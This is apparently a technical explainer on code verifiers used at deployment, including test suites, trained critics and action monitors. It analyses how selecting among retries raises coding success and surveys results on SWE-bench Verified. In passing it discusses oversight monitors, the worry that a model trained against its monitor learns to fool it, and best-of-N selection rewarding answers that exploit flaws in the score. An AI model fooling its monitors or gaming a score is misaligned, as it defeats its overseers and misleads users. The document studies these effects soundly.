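# Code verifiers used at deployment and their effect on coding capability

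## What is a deployment-time code verifier, and why might it seem capability-neutral?

A code verifier is anything that checks whether a program, a change to a program or an action by a coding agent is acceptable. The oldest kind is the test suite, a collection of short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. Since language models began to write software, engineers have added models that score code, models that write reviews of it, and monitors that approve or refuse the commands an agent proposes.

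Developers can use a verifier's judgments during training, as the reward from which a model learns, or in deployment, to check the finished model's output without changing the model. Companies use verifiers in deployment to get better code, and safety researchers use them to keep AI systems under control. Some of those researchers would prefer to work on oversight without making AI systems more capable, and a verifier used only in deployment seems to let them do that. Whether such a verifier leaves coding ability unchanged depends on what "ability" means and on what the system does with the verifier's judgments.

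### One bug from start to finish

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, once had a bug in kernS, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression. The function crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because one line used a variable named kern before it had a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), an article about a benchmark built from such bugs, includes the bug report and the test that came with the fix.

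Suppose a developer gives this bug report to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. The model is called the generator because it writes the code. It opens the file and proposes a change, known as a patch, that stops the crash by catching the error and making the function return nothing instead of the answer. A verifier then runs a one-line test asserting that kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") equals 2*x/(x-1). The comparison fails, so the verifier rejects the patch.

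The software around the model determines what happens next. It may stop and give the developer nothing, or it may ask the model for another patch, with or without showing it the failed comparison. If it asks, and the new patch gives kern a value on every path through the function, the test passes, the verifier accepts the patch, and the developer has a working repair. None of this changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

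### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers to deploy are tests that already exist, which come with either the project or the task. For example, *Route-Align-Verify for Functional Correctness in Code Generation* (2026) ranks candidate programs by the public tests that accompany MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Compilers and type checkers are also simple to deploy. *Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rust compiler to check code that a model translates from C. This check is exact but narrow, because a program can compile and still compute the wrong thing.

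Where no tests exist, a model can write some, but this adds a way to fail. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) separates cases where no correct program is generated from cases where one is, but the generated tests don't distinguish it from the wrong ones. In a third case, the tests are informative but the rule that combines them still chooses badly. Generated tests can also share the generator's mistake. In *Verification Trap* (2026), the generator and verifier were both given a prompt containing a false premise about the task, and programs that fitted the premise were strongly supported by the verifier's own tests but failed the hidden ones. Removing the premise from only the verifier's prompt, while keeping the same pool of programs, reduced the problem for all three verifiers tested.

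A trained critic is a model that has learned to predict whether code or an action is good, and it returns a score without running any tests. The critic in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) starts from a language model of about four billion parameters and learns from preference data, which its developers built from 500 successful runs by two much stronger coding agents. It scores each action that an agent proposes while working on a repository, predicting what the action will do to the code and whether it advances the task. This verifier was itself trained, but the distinction that matters below is whether developers use its scores to train the generator.

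A reviewing model reads a patch, sometimes with access to the whole repository, and writes comments on it. OpenAI's code reviewer does this for patches written by humans and by models.

An action monitor checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. The verifier in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) is an action monitor, although its main purpose is to make execution reliable. It runs before every action that could change something outside the agent. Actions that only read, such as taking a screenshot, skip the check because they cannot corrupt anything. The verifier's inputs are the action's code, an explanation of the step, the current state of the screen and the actions already executed. Operators can adjust its acceptance threshold.

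A monitor here means a verifier used for oversight, usually to catch harmful or unauthorised actions. The term describes the verifier's purpose rather than its mechanism. A critic that scores a command for usefulness and a monitor that scores the same command for danger both sit between the agent and the computer, and both return a number that the surrounding software compares with a threshold.

### Training use and deployment use

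When a verifier is used in training, the generator makes many attempts, the verdicts become rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The model therefore still writes code differently after the verifier is switched off. A verdict at deployment leaves the weights unchanged. Even if the SymPy agent had received ten rejections, the model would approach the next bug just as it approached this one, unless the system had stored something from the episode.

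*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction among methods that improve models after release. Test-time learning changes some lasting state of the deployed model, such as its weights or memory. Test-time scaling spends extra computation on search, verification or tools, typically without leaving lasting changes. The survey counts both as ways of improving a system's behaviour, so on its account a system can improve while its weights stay fixed. It also separates out a third practice, in which a developer keeps signals from deployment and uses them in a later round of training. A company that logs its monitor's verdicts in October and fine-tunes on them in December has used the monitor for training, even if the monitor was labelled a deployment-time tool in October. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement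 Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) recommends this practice, with records of verifier-guided work used to train the next model.

"Monitoring only" is the policy of using a verifier at deployment but never as a training signal. The usual argument for it is that a model trained against its monitor may learn to fool it, which is a separate concern from capability.

### What a system can do with a verdict

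Keeping verdicts away from the weights still leaves open what the deployed system does with them. There are five basic possibilities:

- Record it. The patch or command goes through regardless, and a person may read the log later.
- Block. A rejected patch never reaches the user, or a rejected command never runs, and the task ends there.
- Allow a retry. The generator makes another attempt without learning why the last one failed.
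- Return a reason. The failed test, error message or written objection goes into the generator's input, and the next attempt takes it into account.
- Rank attempts. The generator produces several candidates and the system submits the one the verifier prefers.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a retry without feedback draws again from the same probability distribution over programs. Adding the verifier's diagnostics to the input changes that distribution without changing the model's weights.

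One verifier can serve several of these uses. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, the critic first scores the agent's initial action, and the agent executes it immediately if the score is high. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the critic ranks them. A description of a deployed system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the system uses its verifier.

### Measuring capability and the quality of verdicts

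The standard measure of a code generator is pass@1, the share of tasks that it solves with a single attempt. Coverage, also called pass@n, is the share of tasks for which at least one of n attempts is correct. If a single attempt at some task succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts include a correct one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 20% and five attempts, the expression comes to about 67%. Averaging it over all tasks gives coverage, which measures how often the generator produces at least one correct program. It doesn't measure whether anyone could pick that program out of the five. Galanti and colleagues found that pass@1 often changes substantially with model size, while coverage changes much less.

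A verifier also has a true acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a correct attempt, and a false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A verifier that checked only whether kernS still crashed would have falsely accepted the patch that returns nothing. Verifiers can also reject correct attempts. One task in the original SWE-bench, the benchmark behind the SymPy example, concerns a parameter that the scikit-learn library ignored, and its test requires a warning whose exact wording appears nowhere in the bug report. OpenAI notes that it would be nearly impossible to pass without having seen the test. A verifier like that has a true acceptance rate close to zero.

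A score can also describe either model capability, which is what the weights achieve in one unaided attempt, or system capability, which is what the model achieves together with its tools, verifiers and retries. The two can differ greatly. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around it. The SWE-bench site therefore has a full leaderboard, which admits systems with several attempts and a review stage, and a separate "bash only" comparison, in which every model gets the same minimal agent loop.

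Published success rates do not always separate the model's performance from the system's. *Sketch-and-Verify* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) generates up to 100 candidate programs per problem, runs them, chooses one by comparing their behaviour, and reports the chosen program's success rate as "pass@1". The label is defensible because only one program is submitted, but the number measures the system rather than the model alone.

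SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human developers checked for fairness. Each task comes from a real, resolved bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code but not the tests. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it, to check whether the agent's patch fixes the bug, and tests that passed both before and after, to check whether the patch breaks anything else. The patch counts only if it passes both sets. The benchmark uses these hidden tests to measure performance, whereas a deployed verifier has to work with whatever evidence is available before anyone knows the right answer.

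### The case for neutrality

A deployed verifier might seem to leave capability unchanged because deployment does not change the model's weights, which hold whatever the model knows about programming. This is true of model capability as defined above, since the model's unaided pass@1 is the same before and after the verifier is added.

A verifier that only filters programs also cannot make a single attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose the generator writes a correct program with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct program with probability t. The user then receives a correct program with probability p × t. This equals p if the verifier accepts every correct program and is lower if it rejects any. Safety engineers usually discuss monitors in similar terms, worrying about an "alignment tax", a loss of speed or usefulness. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz,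 Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents keeping that tax low as a design goal.

If a verifier only accepts, rejects or ranks programs, every program that reaches the user comes from the generator. Checking therefore can't supply a correct solution that the generator would never produce. For example, Jiang and colleagues found two problems, out of the 164 in their benchmark, that no method they tried could solve with any of the three models they tested.

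The verifier may not be able to program. Recognising a correct program is often much easier than producing one, a difference that researchers call the generation-verification gap. Repairing kernS requires understanding the function, while checking the repair only requires running one line. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes code generation as a division of labour along this gap, in which a model searches for candidate programs and a compiler or test suite confirms them without having to discover the solution. The gap does not always exist: *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no gap for a model answering factual questions and another with cases where models generate better than they verify. For code with decent tests, though, the gap is wide, so the verifier seems only to check programs and contribute no skill of its own.

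Two papers make claims close to capability neutrality. Jiang and colleagues write in an appendix on broader impacts that their method does not "change what tasks an LLM can perform", and they report that it raises the score of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, from 85.4% with one answer per problem to 92.1%. Zhou and colleagues write that their technique releases no "new generative capabilities", and they report that checking code during generation raised the share of C programs translated into compiling Rust by 30.7 percentage points over the same frozen model without checks. Both statements are reasonable if they refer to the weights, or to what the model might produce in a lucky sample, but they are hard to reconcile with the papers' own results if they refer to what the deployed system gets done.

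Nobody writing about oversight appears to have stated the claim so plainly, although it is assumed in the distinction between monitoring a model and improving it. The closest argument is in *Oversight Assistants Turning Compute into Understanding*, where a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce argues for decoupling oversight abilities from general capabilities, meaning that a specialised overseer can be strong without a frontier model inside it. That argument does not address how attaching such an overseer affects the coding agent. Others doubt that oversight and capabilities can be separated at all. The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes research on supervising tasks too hard for unaided humans as looking "mostly like capabilities research", and *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), a study of verification at inference,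 lists enhancing model capabilities among the applications of verification.

The p × t calculation assumed that the system makes one attempt and that the verdict is final. The agent that repaired kernS got a second attempt because a verifier rejected its first. Can the deployed system complete more tasks than before, even if the weights don't change and the verifier writes no code? If so, which uses of a verdict make that possible?

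## How does choosing among several attempts raise the success rate?

A deployed system can complete more tasks if it makes several attempts and uses a verifier to choose among them. A generator that solves a task three times in ten will probably solve it at least once in five attempts, and an informative verifier lets the system submit a correct attempt more often than picking at random would. Three rates determine the size of the gain.

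### The success formula

Take a single task. Let p be the probability that one attempt is correct, t the verifier's true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate. The generator writes a correct attempt and the verifier accepts it with probability

a = tp.

The generator writes a wrong attempt and the verifier accepts it anyway with probability f(1 − p). Adding the two gives the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt at all:

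s = a + f(1 − p).

Now let the system draw N independent attempts and submit one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Two things must happen before a correct program reaches the user. First, the verifier has to accept at least one attempt. It rejects all N with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. Second, the accepted attempt that the system picks has to be correct, which has probability a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The success rate is the product:

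(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves this formula by imagining that the attempts arrive in random order. Picking an accepted attempt at random is then the same as picking the first accepted one. The formula therefore also covers a coding agent that makes one attempt at a time, learns nothing from rejections, and stops when the verifier accepts an attempt.

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but do not change the first, so the success rate can never exceed a/s, the precision ceiling. The ceiling is below 100% if the verifier accepts any incorrect attempts. With a perfect verifier (t = 1 and f = 0), the ceiling is 100% and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that at least one attempt is correct.

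The ceiling is easier to understand in odds. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is correct are p to 1 − p. After an acceptance they are tp to f(1 − p), so acceptance multiplies the odds by t/f. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by nine. If t equals f, the multiplier is one and selection is random, so a/s equals p and no number of attempts raises the success rate above p. If t is even slightly larger than f, the ceiling is above p, and with enough retries the system will beat the generator's unaided solve rate.

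*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for cases where a check covers only part of an answer, such as one finding in a medical image. The maximum improvement in selection from extra checks grows with the square root of the new information they provide about which candidate is right, so checks that provide no new information don't improve selection.

### A worked example

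Suppose that 30% of attempts are correct, and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of incorrect ones. It then accepts 34% of all attempts, made up of 27% that are correct and 7% that are incorrect. The ceiling on the success rate from choosing among accepted attempts is therefore 0.27/0.34, or about 79%.

| System | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Nothing submitted |
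|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verifier | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Verifier, N = 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| Verifier, N = 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| Verifier, N = 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Verifier, unlimited attempts | 79% | 21% | 0% |

The second row shows the filter from the neutrality argument. The filter lowers the solve rate from 30% to 27% but removes nine-tenths of the wrong programs. A developer who measured only this row would conclude that the verifier makes the system safer and slightly less capable.

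A second attempt raises the solve rate to about 45%, which is already enough to reverse the conclusion about capability. With five attempts, the solve rate is more than twice the unaided rate. At least one of ten attempts is correct 97% of the time, and the verifier lets the system find and submit a correct program 78% of the time.

Retries also increase the share of tasks on which a wrong program gets through, from 7% at one attempt to 20% at ten. That is still far below the 70% without a verifier, but users have less reason to look for mistakes in a program that has passed the check. In this example, correct and wrong submissions increase in the same proportion, 27 to 7, so an accepted program is equally likely to be correct however many attempts are allowed.

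Iyengar's measurements on SWE-bench Verified show the first effect, using public records of a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that attempted 492 of the benchmark's tasks at least 22 times each. The verifier is a language model that reads a patch without running it and returns a probability that the patch is correct. With one attempt per task and no verifier, the agent resolved 32.5% of the tasks. When the system submitted only patches that scored at least 0.5, it resolved 25.1%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a t of about 77%, the share of correct patches that the verifier accepted.

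### Two kinds of verifier error

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) stated the precision ceiling earlier, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and concluded from it that a weak model sometimes can't catch up with a strong one by resampling, whatever the budget. This happens when the strong model's single-attempt solve rate is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted programs that are correct. For example, the generator in the table can never match a model that solves the same task 85% of the time on the first attempt.

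The experiments used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and MBPP. The benchmarks' original tests served as the verifier, and much larger test suites for the same problems determined which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often, and several models could not have reached GPT-4o's single-attempt score with any number of attempts. The setup favoured resampling in one respect, because the verifier never rejected a correct program.

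False rejections matter less in theory than false acceptances. If f is zero, a verifier that rejects half of the correct programs only makes the system wait longer for an acceptance. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, relies on this asymmetry when it audits its own tests. The audit found 28 defects, of which 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances, and the study treats those two as the ones that could limit resampling. When f is above zero, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because they remove correct programs from the accepted pool and leave the wrong ones in. In the worked example, halving t from 90% to 45% lowers the ceiling from 79% to 66%.

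Verifiers written by language models may have a true acceptance rate that low. *Veritas* (2026) had several coding agents write verifiers for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done at a command line. Depending on the agent, the verifiers accepted 30% to 52% of the reference solutions, which pass the official tests. A missing verdict counted as an error, which partly explains the low rates for agents that often failed to deliver a verifier. The verifiers were much better at rejecting a candidate that did nothing. For most agents, they did so on more than 80% of the tasks.

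Whether retries can make up for such rejections depends on how the rejections are distributed across tasks. Stroebl and colleagues noted that a verifier might reject every correct solution to a task, but left open whether this happens in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests model-written programs that check agents' work, provides evidence that it does. Between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task, good or bad. In one batch, about a third of the 222 verifiers did this. On those tasks t is zero, so retries cannot help. On the other tasks t is much higher than the average suggests, so retries work well.

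### How strict should the verifier be?

When a verifier returns a score, the best acceptance threshold depends on how many attempts the system can make. Lowering the threshold raises both t, the share of correct attempts accepted, and f, the share of incorrect attempts accepted. With one attempt, the success rate is tp, where p is the probability that an attempt is correct, so the best policy is to accept everything. With unlimited attempts, the threshold affects the success rate only through the ratio t/f, which is usually higher when the threshold is strict.

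Two verifiers from *AgentProofBench* (2026) illustrate the trade-off. The benchmark concerns web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, but the rates can stand in for any strict and lenient pair. The strict verifier is a program that a model writes once and the system reuses. It accepted 77.8% of successful outcomes and 3.5% of failed ones. The lenient one asks a model for a fresh judgment each time, and it accepted 98.6% and 31.7%. Putting these rates into the formula, with p at 30% as before, gives the following success rates:

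| Attempts | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 30% |
| 2 | 41% | 44% |
| 3 | 54% | 51% |
| 5 | 70% | 56% |
| 10 | 86% | 57% |

The lenient verifier gives a higher success rate with one or two attempts, and the strict one does with three or more. By ten attempts, the lenient verifier has reached its maximum success rate of 57%, while the strict one is still rising towards its maximum of just over 90%.

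Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified with a planner that estimates the relevant rates from a small labelled sample and picks the configuration with the highest predicted success. The planner used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Compared with the best choice for each number of attempts, a fixed threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and using no verifier lowered it by 3.6.

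### Submitting the highest-scoring attempt

A system with scores can also submit the highest-scoring attempt without applying a threshold. It then always submits something, so with one attempt its success rate is p, with no loss from filtering.

Iyengar gives a formula for this case too. Let Y be the score of a correct attempt, and let H(y) be the probability that a randomly drawn attempt scores below y. Ignoring ties, the success rate with N attempts is

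N × p × E[H(Y)ᴺ⁻¹],

where E is the average over the scores of correct attempts. Any of the N attempts may come first, it must be correct, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, and the success rate approaches the share of correct attempts among those with the very highest scores. The ceiling a/s depended on all accepted attempts. This one depends only on the extreme top of the ranking, where a few bad errors matter a great deal.

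Suppose the generator again solves the task 30% of the time, and the patch that a critic scores highest is chosen. Of all attempts, 27% are correct and get a good score, 72% get a low score (including the other 3% that are correct), and 1% are wrong but get a perfect score. The success rate is then 30% with one attempt and about 87% with ten. With a hundred attempts it falls to about 37%, because the pool usually contains a wrong patch with a perfect score, which is chosen over the correct ones.

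*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses choosing the highest-scoring of N attempts as a contest between the top scores of correct and incorrect answers. More attempts can steadily raise the success rate or eventually lower it. The decline is a form of reward hacking, in which selection favours answers that score well because of flaws in the score. If scores follow bell curves, the decline can occur when the scores of wrong answers vary widely, even if wrong answers score lower on average. On a single task, the success rate of choosing randomly among accepted attempts never falls as N grows.

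Whether it works better to choose the highest-scoring attempt or to accept or reject each attempt depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that submitting the top-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold tested once the agent had two or more attempts, with a lead of 4.4 points at 16 attempts. A task counted as failed if no patch passed the threshold. Results outside programming were mixed. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing answers by a score that combines many weak verifiers was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts from language models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than a system that asked a single model for a verdict.

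*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares top-score selection with rejection sampling, which keeps drawing attempts until one passes the threshold. Rejection sampling does better for the same amount of computation, but the two methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited computation. Rejection sampling's advantage at equal computation is consistent with the SWE-bench result, because the threshold system there had a fixed number of attempts and could end with nothing. The paper also shows that, for either method, results at low computation generally cannot predict results at high computation. The hundred-attempt example shows why this holds for top-score selection, because someone who stopped at ten attempts would probably not notice the 1% of patches that later ruin the result.

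### When attempts fail together

The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that p is known for that task. A benchmark score averages over many tasks, and using it as p can badly overstate the gain from retries.

A generator that always solves 30% of its tasks and never solves the other 70% has a pass@1 of 30%, like the generator in the worked example. With the same verifier and one attempt, its results are also identical: 27% correct, 7% wrong and 66% with nothing submitted. With ten attempts, it still solves only 30% of its tasks, but wrong submissions rise to about 46%. Retries recover the correct programs that the verifier rejected the first time, but on tasks the generator can't solve, they only give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong program.

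Real generators lie between the two. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The correct method is to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. Near-duplicate attempts at the same task would also violate the assumption that attempts are independent. Iyengar does not model them, and acknowledges that this could bias the predictions when N is large.

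Drawing attempts from two different models helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH gained 1.6 points, while independent failures would have produced a gain of five. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not resolved by any of the 175 submitted systems.

A verifier's errors are also correlated, so running it again on the same candidate does little to improve its verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that averaging 16 evaluations of each candidate, instead of using one, raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent bias.

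Majority votes can even lower the precision ceiling, because t/f falls when a vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500 and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised f from 50.7% to 53.4% and t from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ratio fell slightly, and the vote lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but overall success hardly changed. On GPQA, however, the vote reduced false acceptances by a quarter, and the success rate with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 points.

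Software teams can accidentally weaken a verifier by using flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a pipeline that reruns such tests until they pass selects for lucky runs. Suppose each run independently accepts wrong code 10% of the time and correct code 90% of the time. Allowing up to three runs raises f to 27% and t to almost 100%. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the code is correct by less than four instead of by nine, and the ceiling in the worked example drops from 79% to 61%. The paper recommends recording every rerun so developers can see how many runs a pass required.

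### How many attempts are worth making?

If the verifier is exact, extra attempts can't produce a wrong submission, and the only reason to stop is to save resources. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies a system with an unreliable score that takes few resources to compute and an exact verifier that takes many, such as a full run of hidden tests. The most efficient policy is to verify a candidate only if its chance of passing exceeds a break-even value, which depends on the resources needed to draw another candidate and to verify one. Programming problems differ so much in how many attempts they need that no fixed number suits them all. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, the paper's adaptive method used 5.5 times fewer resources on average than the most efficient fixed policy with the same success rate. The comparison left out problems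 for which no sampled program was correct.

With an imperfect verifier, the harm from wrong submissions also matters. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system one point for submitting a correct program, nothing for submitting none, and a penalty of zero, one, two, four or eight points for submitting a wrong one that had passed the tests. They treated computation as free. On HumanEval, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a four-point penalty, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared.

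The best number of attempts is finite because the system faces a mix of easy and hard tasks. It finishes most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on most of the remaining tasks, the generator is usually wrong. A single task with a constant solve rate would have no such limit. In the worked example, there are 27 correct submissions for every 7 wrong ones at any N, so further attempts always add value if the harm from a wrong submission is less than about 3.9 times the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is greater than that, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

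Stroebl and colleagues model repeated attempts with two groups of tasks, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model solves the easy tasks, 58% of the total, with probability 0.87 per attempt, and the hard ones with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the system submits a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one 11%. If the tests reject that attempt, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and the second attempt produces a correct submission 26% of the time and a wrong one 19%. By the third attempt, a wrong submission is more likely than a correct one, 21% against 15%. If the harm from a wrong submission equals the benefit of a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one.

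*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in mathematical reasoning when people checked the accepted answers by hand. The study was about choosing examples for training, but its measurement applies equally to deployment. It grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an answer the verifier accepted and at least one it rejected. Among the accepted answers, 28% were wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models used as judges also found that the error rate rose, but they found fewer than half as many errors as people did in the last group.

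The number of attempts a model needed is evidence about whether its patch is correct. A patch that passed on the eighth try deserves more suspicion than one that passed the same tests on the first, because the earlier failures suggest a hard task. If a system reports only that the patch was accepted, the user can't see how many attempts it took.

The best number of attempts also varies between models, for reasons Stroebl and colleagues could not identify. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. It rose much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, so more attempts were worthwhile. They do not estimate how much harm a wrong submission does in any real deployment, but suggest that in security-critical software it may far exceed the benefit of a correct one. In their two-group model, if the harm is more than about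 five times the benefit, even the first attempt is not worth submitting.

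## How large are the measured gains from selection?

In published experiments on code, choosing among several attempts has raised the solve rate by amounts ranging from less than one percentage point to about fifteen. In all but one of the experiments below, the developers never trained the generator with the verifier that chose among its attempts, so the gains come only from using the verifier at deployment.

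### Random choice as the baseline

A score after selection should be reported with two other scores. The lower one is the score from submitting one of the same attempts at random, which on average equals the pool's pass@1. The upper one is coverage, which no selector can exceed. The selector's contribution is its score minus the random-choice score. Dividing this by the difference between coverage and the random-choice score gives the share of the possible gain that the selector achieved.

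Choosing at random among a system's own attempts is a better baseline than another system's published score. A system built to make ten attempts usually differs from a single-attempt system in other ways too, such as how much code the model reads or how often it tests its work. Those differences improve every attempt, so they also raise the score from random choice, and subtracting that score removes their effect from the measured gain.

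DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, generated very large numbers of programs per problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then ran the rest on generated inputs and grouped together programs that gave the same outputs. CodeT (2023) had a language model write tests, with both inputs and expected outputs, and used them to choose among programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured only coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, and found that it often rises by a similar amount each time the number of attempts doubles, including on SWE-bench. That result showed how much a perfect selector could gain but left open how to build a good one.

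In *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten candidate patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It also wrote a test script for each patch and revised each pair for up to eight rounds. A randomly chosen patch resolved the issue 45.8% of the time, and at least one of the ten patches did so for 69.8% of issues. The best selector reached 57.4%, which is 11.6 points above random choice and about half of the possible gain. The 45.8% already includes any gain from running tests and revising, so the 11.6 points measure selection alone.

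The study compared four ways of choosing among ten patches. The simplest ran ten test scripts on every patch and chose the patch that passed the most. Asking a model to choose from all ten patches worked less well, but asking it to choose from only the three with the most passes worked better than either. The best method also started from those three, but let the model write new tests to tell them apart and see how each patch behaved.

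Running the whole system cost about $2,300. Selection accounted for $132 of that, or 6%, while writing the patches and their tests accounted for almost 80%.

Ehrlich and colleagues also applied their best selector to a pool of five patches per issue, one from their own system and one from each of the top four systems on the leaderboard at the time. Random choice scored 60.9%, the selector scored 66.2%, and coverage was 80.8%. The best system in the pool scored 62.8% alone, so a developer who already had access to it would gain 3.4 points from selection, compared with the 5.3-point gain over random choice. Gains from pools that mix models need to be measured against both random choice and the best single system.

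### Critics that never run the code

Running tests requires a working copy of each project with all its dependencies, which can be slow and fragile. Critics avoid this by reading the agent's work instead. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains such a critic and classifies coding-agent verifiers partly by whether they judge only the outcome, such as the submitted patch, or also the process that produced it.

OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, built critics that evaluate an agent's whole run. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict a value for every action in the run. To produce the training targets, the developers ran unit tests on the finished work and gave the last action a 1 if everything passed and a 0 otherwise. Each earlier action received 0.99 times the value of the next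 one, so an action 50 steps before a successful finish has a target of about 0.61, and every action in a failed run has a target of zero. The critic needs no tests at deployment. Using it to select among five attempts per task raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%, with no change to the underlying model.

Most everyday programming has no hidden tests for a critic to learn from. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a later critic that learned from real sessions with users. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, divided these sessions into about 150,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent declaring the work finished. Their main measure of success was code survival, the fraction of a segment's code that remained in the final merged change, but they could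 compute it for only 4% of segments. To make use of the other segments, they had a language model label every segment for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests, and trained the critic to predict both the features and the outcome.

A critic can be measured by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for a critic that guesses. On real outcomes, critics trained only on benchmark runs scored between 0.45 and 0.48, and the critic trained on code survival scored 0.69. A critic's success on a benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of how much it would help in ordinary use.

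On SWE-bench Verified tasks with mixed outcomes, where at least one of eight attempts succeeded and at least one failed, choosing the attempt the critic rated highest solved 73.8% of tasks, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Selection cannot change the result on other tasks, so the gain on the full benchmark would be much smaller: 15.9 points multiplied by the share of tasks with mixed outcomes. If a third of tasks were mixed, it would be about five points, close to the 5.8-point gain from the 2025 critic. A perfect critic would solve every mixed task, so this critic achieved 38% of the possible gain over random choice.

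OpenHands also tested early stopping, which accepts the first attempt that scores above a threshold. This gained 17.7 points over random choice on the mixed tasks and needed an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight. An average of 0.35 extra attempts could add little more than 20 points even if the critic never rejected a correct patch, so most of its rejections must have been right. Early stopping is the use of a verdict that most resembles a monitor sending work back.

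A critic can also compare patches with one another. R4P, the verifier in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), reads an issue with four candidate patches and predicts which are correct. When models judged patches one at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 57% of the wrong ones and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 76%. Judging patches in groups brought both rates below 35%, although the models then rejected more correct patches. One patch can reveal a dependency or an edge case that another misses, which partly makes up for not running the code. R4P takes less than a second per patch, while running the benchmark's tests took 56 seconds on average.

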